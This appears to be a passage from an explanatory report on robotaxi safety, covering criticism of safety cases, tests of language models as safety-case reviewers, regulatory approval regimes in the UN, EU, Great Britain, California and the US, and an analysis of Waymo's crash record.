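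A robotaxi company could make the same mistake. A fleet with 50 million miles and no deaths will look safe to the people who built it, although that distance proves little, as the chapter on test miles explained. An engineer who writes the safety case already believing the fleet is safe will look for documents that support that belief.

Critics and supporters of safety cases draw opposite lessons from the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses it as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. But the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. According to Risktec's *The folly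 of 'paper safety'*, Haddon-Cave wanted to reform the method by renaming the documents "Risk Cases" and keeping them short, home-grown and easy to understand.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known general criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. If a company has to show that its system is safe, its staff will look for evidence of safety and may overlook other evidence. The regulator then reads a document that leads it through the company's reasoning. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) preferred rules that prescribe a specific process, because a company that has to follow every step cannot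 choose which information to provide.

Her second point is that nobody has good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. In the same 2011 paper she wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore regulator who had worked on the safety case rules, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source for this and that the North Sea figures did not support it. But those figures start in the late 1990s, several years after the rules came in, so they cannot show whether accident rates fell after the change. Wilkinson agreed that there were few rigorous studies and relied on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards, mixed views on safety culture, and complaints about cost.

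Ten years later, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who themselves work on safety cases, found that there was still very little research on whether the method works as a whole (*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, 2021). They accepted confirmation bias as a credible objection, but rejected as false the premise that developers write safety cases only at the end. Loba and colleagues' account of the car industry suggests that carmakers often do write them only at the end.

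The lack of proof is partly because major accidents are too rare to show the effect of one method, which is also why the test mileage needed is so large. The same lack of proof counts against detailed rules, because Leveson has no controlled comparison in their favour either. Detailed rules, which she prefers, are also harder to apply to robotaxis than to older technology. Wilkinson points out that the American nuclear submarine fleet, which she offers as a model, consists of a few similar designs under one operator, while oil platforms differ widely. Robotaxi fleets are uniform too, but nobody yet knows which fixed process would make a neural network reliable at spotting pedestrians. Until someone does, a rulebook could not specify the most important step, and a company would still have to justify its own method.

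### How to make the argument honest

If bias is the problem, someone must be assigned to disagree. Squair (2014), an engineer who answered Leveson in the same thread, would treat the claim that a system is safe as a scientific hypothesis and challenge it with independent methods and evidence. He would trust a case even more if its author had to argue that the system was unsafe. Searching for defeaters makes some of this challenge part of the ordinary work, although a company can game it by listing doubts that are easy to answer. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and listed 16 things to record about each defeater, including who raised it and with what expertise, which risk remains after the answer, and what should prompt the team to revisit it. They also want developers to keep the objections they rejected, which would help most here because a reviewer could see which doubts the company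 had dismissed and why.

Wilkinson replies to Leveson mainly by pointing to independent assessment. He says that British and Australian offshore regulators rely on rigorous challenge by officials with enough status and pay to do it well. But the Nimrod shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough, since QinetiQ had that role. Reviewers also know far less about the system than its developers do. According to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, reviewers may have to search hundreds of pages for the argument, and can end up checking mainly how the document looks.

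Some practitioners doubt that the bias is as strong as Leveson believes. Ladkin (2014), writing in the same thread, asked why it did not affect civil aviation engineers who approve designs on the regulator's behalf. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* reported no sign of systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. That report reflects one person's experience, and members of a profession would find it hard to notice a bias they all share.

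A safety case also goes out of date. If a company updates its software every two weeks, it has to revise its argument 26 times a year. Loba and colleagues want such revisions to begin with the first design and continue for as long as the vehicle is in service. The tree structure helps because it shows which evidence still applies. When the developers replace our robotaxi's perception software, the sub-goal about noticing people loses its support, but the 150,000 logged stops still count as long as the brakes and their controls are unchanged. The company can replay the recorded encounters, including those from wet nights, through the new software overnight. These replays are limited because the recorded pedestrians cannot react if the new software brakes later than the old software did.

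### Language models as reviewers

This checking takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have begun to test whether AI can do some of it. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues gave four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four existing safety cases, including one for a drug pump and one for part of Baidu's driving software. The models reviewed each case for comprehension, correct notation, completeness of expression and weaknesses in the argument. The researchers used three styles of instruction and ran each five times, producing 960 reviews. One researcher scored them all from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague.

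With step-by-step instructions and a worked example, DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 (lower is better). The other three models' best averages ranged from 2.19 to 2.53. With only a short description of the task, every model scored 2.9 or worse. The reviews were usually informative but less often useful. Finding defeaters is the skill that matters most against confirmation bias, but even with the example, average usefulness on that task was between 3.0 and 3.55.

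The mistakes would waste a reviewer's time. The drug pump's case used the same label for two goals, one with supporting evidence and one without, and Gemini reported that both lacked it. Models also flagged documents as missing when the researchers had not given them those documents. The models' quality scores for the cases agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict, or less often. The study had no list of known faults to compare the reviews with, so it could not measure how many real problems the models missed. Its models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

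Human reviewers do not agree much either. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 171 AI-written defeaters for two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had rated how well each defeater explained what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On why a flaw in the cruise control case mattered, the experts gave the same rating to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, compared with 57% expected by chance.

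Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on the defeaters that both experts had rated the same. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, which combines how many of its ratings were right with how many cases of each rating it found. This is a good result for reproducing shared opinions, but the hard cases are those on which the experts disagree, where the program has no correct answer to learn from. The researchers also cite an objection from Mallory Graydon, a NASA safety researcher, that people increasingly use "defeater" for hazards and failures instead of flaws in reasoning, so a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

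Officials are already interested in using AI to write the documents. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, quote a roadmap in which the American aviation regulator expects AI to generate certification paperwork automatically. AI could recreate the Nimrod's problem with much less effort, producing hundreds of pages of fluent argument that nobody at the company has thought through. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, suggests that people sometimes write good cases because they struggle with them. He thinks developers should have to justify using AI for this work for now, but expects that one day they will have to justify not using it.

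## What evidence do regulators require before deployment?

A developer must have its finished safety case accepted, and who decides depends on the country. For the robotaxi from the first chapter, the decision would be up to an approval authority in the European Union, the transport secretary in Great Britain, and two state agencies in California. The US government would not ask for evidence of how well the car drives. UN rules agreed in June 2026 are meant to give these systems a common basis.

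### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two parallel texts on automated driving systems from Level 3 upwards. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the texts fall under separate agreements. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the EU members. It binds the countries that apply it, and they accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law.

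The manufacturer must submit evidence about its safety management system as well as about the vehicle. This system is the set of processes the company uses to find, control and review risks, and it is open to audit. Under the UN rules, it must cover the automated driving system (ADS) from development through to service on the road, and the duties extend to suppliers and software developers. Regulators have reason to audit the company because the approved software will probably have changed within a year, so they need to know how the company decides that an update is safe.

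The manufacturer submits a safety case for the vehicle, supported by simulation, track tests and real driving, and must show that each of these test environments is credible. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data. Mondaq lists a ban on AI that modifies itself, so a car could not change how it drives by learning while in service.

The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, checks all this. According to Sidley, authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or extra tests if the evidence does not convince them. They may also run their own tests. A proposal from August 2026 for the guidance that will accompany the rules describes what happens if the vehicle seems to fail one. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, an online database of vehicle regulations, the assessor sends the results to the manufacturer, which runs the same tests. The manufacturer develops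 a remedy if it gets the same result; otherwise, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

Allowing repeats after a collision is fair to the manufacturer, since an assessor can release a dummy pedestrian too late. But a repeat without a collision is weak evidence that the first result was wrong. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of ten on average would complete five repeats without a collision 59% of the time. The requirements for the testers' independence are also fairly loose. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a European Commission proposal would not require laboratories to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the usual standard for competence and impartiality.

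### What counts as a pass under the UN rules

The draft rules for automated driving systems set no pass mark. Japan's representative said in March that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The performance requirements are written in words, for example that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No amount of testing can prove that a system will never cause a collision, so the authority has to judge whether the manufacturer's argument is good enough.

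The word "sufficient" leaves much to judgment in a provision on testing the fall-back response, in which a person takes over or the vehicle stops itself when the automated driving system (ADS) cannot continue. An earlier draft of the guidance explained "sufficient" partly through numbers of test users and statistical methods for choosing a sample size. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed removing both, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the Commission's wording, "sufficient" refers to the scope of the tests, and the guidance encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose and why they chose that many.

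A companion proposal of the same date, also in GlobalAutoRegs, still encourages manufacturers to justify their number of participants with calculations and to include participants who are not engineers. But manufacturers can ignore the encouragement. Suppose 20 volunteers sit in a Level 3 car and all of them take over in time when it signals. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only failure rates above about one in seven. To show that no more than one person in 20 would fail, the manufacturer needs 59 volunteers and no failures. An authority that asks only about the range of scenarios might accept the 20-person test without noticing how weak the evidence is.

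The guidance is not final. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a version dated 13 November as an informal document for the World Forum's session that month. The Forum can adopt an official version in March 2027 at the earliest, so the meaning of "sufficient" remains open until then. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that the drafters' testing group deleted its guidance on criticality analysis after failing to reach consensus on any of several options.

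The rules also have gaps. In September the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs). Japan has raised another problem, this one with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. The safety case for pedestrian crossings in the last chapter had separate evidence for noticing a person and for deciding to give way. In an end-to-end system it may be impossible to separate the two, and after a crash it may be hard to find out which one failed.

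Authorities accept each other's approvals, so a lenient approval in one country affects the others. In January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that only receive approvals, and the UK answered that they apply only to authorities that grant them. This is sensible for a small country that would otherwise need its own machine learning experts. But the receiving country then relies on another authority's review of the safety case, and manufacturers have a reason to apply where the review is quickest.

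After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the fleet, investigate problems and report to the authority. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the reports cover "critical and significant occurrences". Crashes are too rare to give an early warning, so the European Commission has studied measures of how close vehicles come to crashing. The study used recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, and time left before a collision scored 0.832. However, the recordings are of human drivers, and an ADS that follows at a safe distance may still crash for other reasons.

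### Regulation 185 is not yet in force

Regulation 185 was still a draft on 30 July, according to a United Nations (2026) notice that gives parties to the 1958 agreement six months, until the end of January 2027, to object. Unless more than one fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force as soon as that period ends. A country that objects will not be bound even if the regulation is adopted. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* was therefore wrong about Regulation 185 when it reported in June that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) correctly gave January 2027.

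Regulation 185 seems unlikely to draw enough objections to block it, given the support it received in June. But no authority can grant a company approval under it until it enters into force, and for at least a few weeks after that, authorities will have no agreed guidance on how to apply it.

Global Technical Regulation 26 has no such waiting period, but it is not binding by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the World Forum's vote establishes the text, and each country is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that cannot do so sends a written notice explaining why. China's representative said in January that China's national rules build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Mondaq expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

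### The European Union

The EU has had its own procedure since 2022, which covers fewer vehicles than the UN rules. Regulation 2022/1426 applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run on a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves. Our robotaxi falls into the first group. A private car that could drive itself anywhere in Europe would not fit any of the three groups.

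The manufacturer must supply an information document in triplicate. The document describes the vehicle's operational design domain, sensors, maps and software architecture, and when the vehicle would request help from a remote operator. In it, the manufacturer also gives its acceptance criteria, explains how it chose its test scenarios and states that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system.

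A national approval authority or its technical service assesses the file and tests the vehicle. The requirements were new to the authorities too, and the Commission has published interpretation documents since 2024 to help authorities apply them consistently. The 2025 additions cover safety management, remote operation and the tests that an authority should run itself (European Commission, 2025).

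To pass, the vehicle must meet the regulation's technical specifications, including tests such as the one with the hidden pedestrian, and the manufacturer must convince the authority with its argument about risk. The figure of one death in ten million hours is only indicative. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, criticised the draft because it mainly tested how the vehicle deals with other vehicles and only occasionally included pedestrians and cyclists, although the rules would allow vehicles into cities (ETSC).

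The March 2026 amendment is stricter and more specific, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car drives to a parking space without its driver. Such a car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in its path. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra test scenarios. The standard tests place an object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp, where a car's sensors may have trouble detecting the ground ahead.

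The amendment defines that object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, as specified by the manufacturer. This is a weakness because a system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could be tested with a larger dummy. The authority can close this gap, if it thinks to do so, by refusing the manufacturer's choice or setting a stricter criterion.

Once the authority has approved a vehicle, the manufacturer reports safety data from vehicles in service. For most uses, the EU also limits registrations to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. At that rate, registering 3,900 vehicles of one type, the number Waymo recalled in June, would take until the third year. The European Commission says technology and rules have developed enough to lift the limit, and it has done so first for valet parking. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* notes that the change took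 effect on 24 March.

EU approval does not give a company the right to run a taxi service. Member states keep the power to regulate how automated vehicles circulate and how local transport services use them, and the European Commission states that they do not have to designate any areas or routes for these vehicles. A robotaxi could therefore have valid EU approval but no city where it is allowed to operate.

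### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the decision into the two steps described in the first chapter, technical approval and authorisation. The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, which designed the system, recommended that technical approval cover a complete vehicle rather than an ADS alone, through either international rules or a new domestic scheme. Approving the whole vehicle is more work for a company that sells its software to several carmakers, but it is safer because the same software may stop a light car in time and a heavy van too late.

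To get authorisation, the company must show that the vehicle can travel "safely" and "legally" with nobody monitoring it. The Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences, but puts no number on either. The ten draft principles discussed earlier are meant to guide how the transport secretary judges this. The Act also requires the company to be of good repute, in good financial standing and able to carry out its duties. A small firm with an excellent car could fail these requirements, which seems right when the company takes over the legal responsibility that a driver used to have.

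Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but none of this is in operation yet, and lawyers expect the full scheme only in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can test on public roads with a safety driver who is ready to take over. The Act also provides for permits for passenger services, which the government planned to use for small commercial pilots from spring 2026. In London and some other places, a permit for a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority. Pilots under these permits could carry passengers before anyone has settled the principles for full authorisation, so the conditions in each permit matter more now than they will later.

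Once a fleet has authorisation, the yearly assessment and the sanctions described earlier apply to it.

### California

California's motor vehicle department requires a separate permit for each of three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The 2026 rules require a safety case and a minimum test mileage that depends on the class of vehicle. The department's April 2025 proposal set the minimum at 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones at each testing stage. The figure is higher for heavy vehicles because they can do more damage and because California had previously kept automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds off its roads.

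California thus sets a numerical threshold, which the UN, the EU and Great Britain avoid. Compliance is easy to check, but it proves little about serious harm. Twenty cars that average 25 mph for ten hours a day would cover 50,000 miles in ten days. If nobody dies in that distance, the zero-event formula rules out only death rates more than 5,000 times the American average. Even over 500,000 miles, human drivers average only roughly one reported crash.

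The mileage is more useful for finding frequent faults. A fault that appears once every 5,000 miles will almost certainly show up in 50,000, while one that appears once every 50,000 miles has more than a one in three chance of not appearing. The minimum therefore keeps out companies that have barely tested their vehicles. For rarer faults, the department has to rely on the safety case. Like the other regulators, it must decide how strong that argument has to be, because no rule sets a standard.

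After deployment, the department can suspend a permit or narrow it. In November, it barred Waymo from the state's motorways but let the company's cars keep running elsewhere. Because the department can withdraw part of a permission, its first decision is less critical than that of a regulator that can only approve or refuse.

### The US government

Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which do not cover driving ability. A company could fit an automated driving system (ADS) into an ordinary car that already complies, and no federal rule would require it to show that the system stops at red lights. The standards mainly cause difficulty for vehicles with unusual designs, such as cars without pedals. NHTSA has examined 81 of the standards in a research project to see how they could apply to such vehicles.

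As a result, our robotaxi needs federal permission because it has no steering wheel, while a more dangerous system in a car with a steering wheel needs none.

Permission comes as an exemption, like the one Zoox received in July 2026. The manufacturer must give grounds, for instance that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA invites public comments and may attach conditions. The law allows up to 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months. An exemption normally lasts no more than two years unless the agency renews it. When NHTSA exempted Nuro's small delivery vehicle in 2020, it required the company to report on how the vehicle operated and to reach out to the communities where it would run.

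The limit of 2,500 cars contains the harm from a bad design, but it also allows a company to gather substantial evidence. If that many cars average 25 mph for 12 hours a day, they drive 274 million miles a year, which is about how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that its fatality rate is no worse than the American average. The exemption therefore lets a company collect evidence in one year that no test programme could provide. Passengers and everyone else on the road bear the risk while it does so, and the public can get the evidence in return only if regulators require the company to report it.

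NHTSA also plans to develop rules and guidance, including performance standards for automated driving. Sidley points out that federal standards must be specific and objective. The UN approach is neither, and the firm thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. An objective driving test is possible, such as having a dummy step out at a fixed distance. But a manufacturer could tune its system to that distance, and a competent driver has to handle other distances too.

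In the meantime, NHTSA relies on voluntary guidance. It opened a consultation on an update on 31 July 2026, and comments may continue until 31 July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). The 15 possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, where Waymo's cars had trouble. NHTSA has also asked for a three-year renewal of its requirement that companies report crashes involving automated and Level 2 systems. The new version has lighter requirements and a sharper focus on "safety critical information" (NHTSA). This reduces paperwork but could slow the agency in finding faults, because minor crashes accumulate fastest and are often the first sign of a fault.

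Congress is considering a larger change, the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026. According to Sidley, it would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. The bill would ask companies for safety cases, but truckers object that nobody would have to verify them.

In the bill's favour, American vehicle law has always relied on checks after sale, and with wider authority over automated driving NHTSA could act on a bad safety case as it does on faulty brakes. But flaws in a safety case are harder to find. The agency can buy a car and repeat a braking test in an afternoon, while checking a safety case means reading hundreds of pages and knowing enough to challenge them. Without a duty to review safety cases, the agency may start reading them only after a crash.

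The truckers' objection is stronger because the bill might replace state permits. At present, only state officials, in states such as California, have to look at a company's evidence before a driverless car goes into service. If federal law displaced those permits and nobody at NHTSA had to read the safety cases, the company's own opinion of its safety case would be the last check before deployment. Requiring NHTSA to review even a sample of safety cases before deployment would answer much of the truckers' complaint, though it would cause some delay and require more expert staff.

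### The requirements compared

| Regime | What the company submits | Who checks it | What counts as a pass | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (in force from the end of January 2027 at the earliest) | Audited safety management system, credible tests, safety case | Approval authority or technical service | No unreasonable risk, at least as good as a competent and careful driver | Monitoring and reports; other countries accept the approval |
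| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | The same | Depends on national law | The same | No effect until a country adopts it |
| European Union | Information document, safety management system, test results | National authority or technical service | Technical specifications and an accepted argument about risk | Reports; 1,500 registrations per type a year, except valet parking |
| Great Britain (full scheme expected in late 2027) | Evidence for approval, then for authorisation, including the company's fitness | Approval authority, then transport secretary | Acceptably safe and legal driving, judged by the safety principles | Annual assessment; authorisation can be withdrawn |
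| California | Safety case and minimum test mileage | Motor vehicle department; utilities commission for paid rides | Mileage reached and permit granted | Permit can be narrowed or suspended |
| US federal | Manufacturer's own certificate, or a request for exemption | NHTSA, usually after sale | Vehicle standards met; no test of driving | Incident reports, investigations, recalls |

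## What have driverless fleets shown since they were released?

Before release, a developer can only predict how safely its cars will drive, but Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough to check the prediction. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They crash much less often than human drivers in the same places, and independent researchers agree. But Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses and through construction zones, and NHTSA says that driverless cars have blocked fire crews and ambulances, almost none of which shows up in the crash rates.

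### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash figures on its website and compares them with the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals below follow from the crash counts if the human rate is treated as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
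| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of injury crash much better than others. At junctions, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear crashes, they had 88 instead of 169, a 48% reduction, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

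Waymo had predicted roughly this pattern. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated a Waymo car in place of the human drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Because the simulation could only replay crashes that people had caused, it could not reveal mistakes that only an automated car would make.

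*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest of these comparisons to pass peer review and covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the paper's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo, whose website uses the same methods, reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes at 170 million miles, so the advantage has not shrunk as the fleet has grown.

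The serious-injury figure is less certain than the others. The percentages are consistent with three such crashes by the end of 2025 and still three by June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 21 over the additional 100 million miles. The improvement may be real, but Waymo counts a serious-injury crash only if its report to NHTSA alleges a serious injury or death and a police report confirms it. If the police report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case as "unknown". Adding three missing cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

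### Which human drivers?

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and mileage for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It adjusts the number of injury crashes upward because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

Adjusting the benchmark for where a fleet drives can change the result a good deal. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre, so they average 2.8. For a robotaxi fleet that does four fifths of its driving in the centre, the benchmark should be 5.2. If the fleet has one injury crash per million miles, its rate is 64% below the first benchmark and 81% below the second.

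*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles. The researchers read the companies' crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% fewer (95% interval 60% to 75%).

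The result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but this was based on three crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later and larger count is more informative here.

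The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo estimates 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the first figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than the 6.71 benchmark but would be 64% lower than 1.9. The 90% figure therefore depends on the adjustment for location, and the fairer figure may lie between the two.

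Waymo employees wrote the main studies, so suspicion is reasonable. But Waymo offers its data for download, and outsiders can match each crash to a federal report. The IIHS result is also consistent with Waymo's studies. However, Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage figures because no national rule requires companies to report mileage, and the crash descriptions they read also came from the companies.

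Those descriptions can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent preprint, used an AI model to read the federal crash narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model concluded this from the narratives in only seven. Human readers may do better, though Teoh and colleagues probably missed some crashes as well. Police were involved in 16% of the 577 crashes they set aside as too minor. If they had counted crashes by police involvement, their total would be about 13% higher, and the 68% would fall to about 64%.

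Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody on board, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause injury. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is also 82%. This is a good reply. The airbag figure is not corrected for unreported human crashes, and correcting it would increase the reduction.

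Other critics say it is unfair to compare a new car full of sensors with the average car and driver. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers in recent models. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. A benchmark of careful drivers is harder to build, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. But if such drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, they would still have had 29, compared with Waymo's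 three.

Some claims are stronger than the data support. On 24 September, Waymo said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, which assumes one injured person in each of the 841 crashes its cars avoided. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the number is about 510. The correction is reasonable, but it is a national estimate, so "at least" is too strong.

### What the miles show about deaths

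Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce about one in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none a third of the time.

At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo's newer data include at most three, the number of crashes in its serious-injury category, unless a police report is missing. So the cars do not appear to be killing more people than human drivers would. But a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time by chance. The large fall in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths too, but this evidence is indirect because the ratio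 of deaths to injuries may differ for robotaxis.

### Fleets that publish no mileage

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for other companies. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage. Waymo was involved in 797 reported crashes over six months, according to Infobae, and in 41% of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph.

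Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes serious enough to report to the police among driverless cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and 64 among Waymo's. Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Without mileage figures, outsiders could not have known beforehand whether Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's.

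Jang's method needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes, human drivers hit the car ahead as often as they are hit from behind. Automated cars hit the car ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit, and the ratio is similar when the largest operator is left out. That is mildly reassuring about the smaller fleets, but the uncertainty is wide, and a fleet with a favorable mix of crashes could still have too many of them.

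Both studies' comparisons stop at the end of 2024, before Tesla launched its robotaxis. Tesla must report its crashes but does not publish its driverless mileage. Less information is available on Chinese operators such as Baidu, because the American reporting order covers only crashes on American roads. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles by month and place, which would allow the same comparison for every fleet in the United States. Until then, Waymo's record does not show how safe other fleets are.

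### School buses

Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses that were letting children on or off. Every American state requires drivers to stop for these buses, so developers knew the rule long before release. The Austin school district caught many of the violations with cameras on its buses. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025, but the district reported more violations afterwards.

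Waymo's comparison includes a crash only if something touches the car, so it leaves out cases where a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Suppose a fleet meets 20,000 stopped school buses a year and drives past one in 100, and a child steps out in one of every 1,000 such cases. The fleet would break the law 200 times a year, about once every school day, but would probably go years without hitting anyone. Counting violations would therefore reveal the problem much sooner than counting injuries.

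### Construction zones

Construction zones are also a predictable part of freeway driving. Waymo's cars drove through some of them at speed, and the company suspended its freeway service in addition to issuing the June recall. By August it was planning driverless tests on freeways in Dallas. The November incident that led to California's freeway ban showed that the June repair had not solved the problem in at least some kinds of construction zone.

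Waymo's published crash rates cover only surface streets. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles to make a comparison. The 95% reduction in serious injuries therefore does not measure safety on freeways, where a mistake at speed is most likely to kill. Even a crash-free freeway record would be weak evidence over a short distance.

### Emergency scenes

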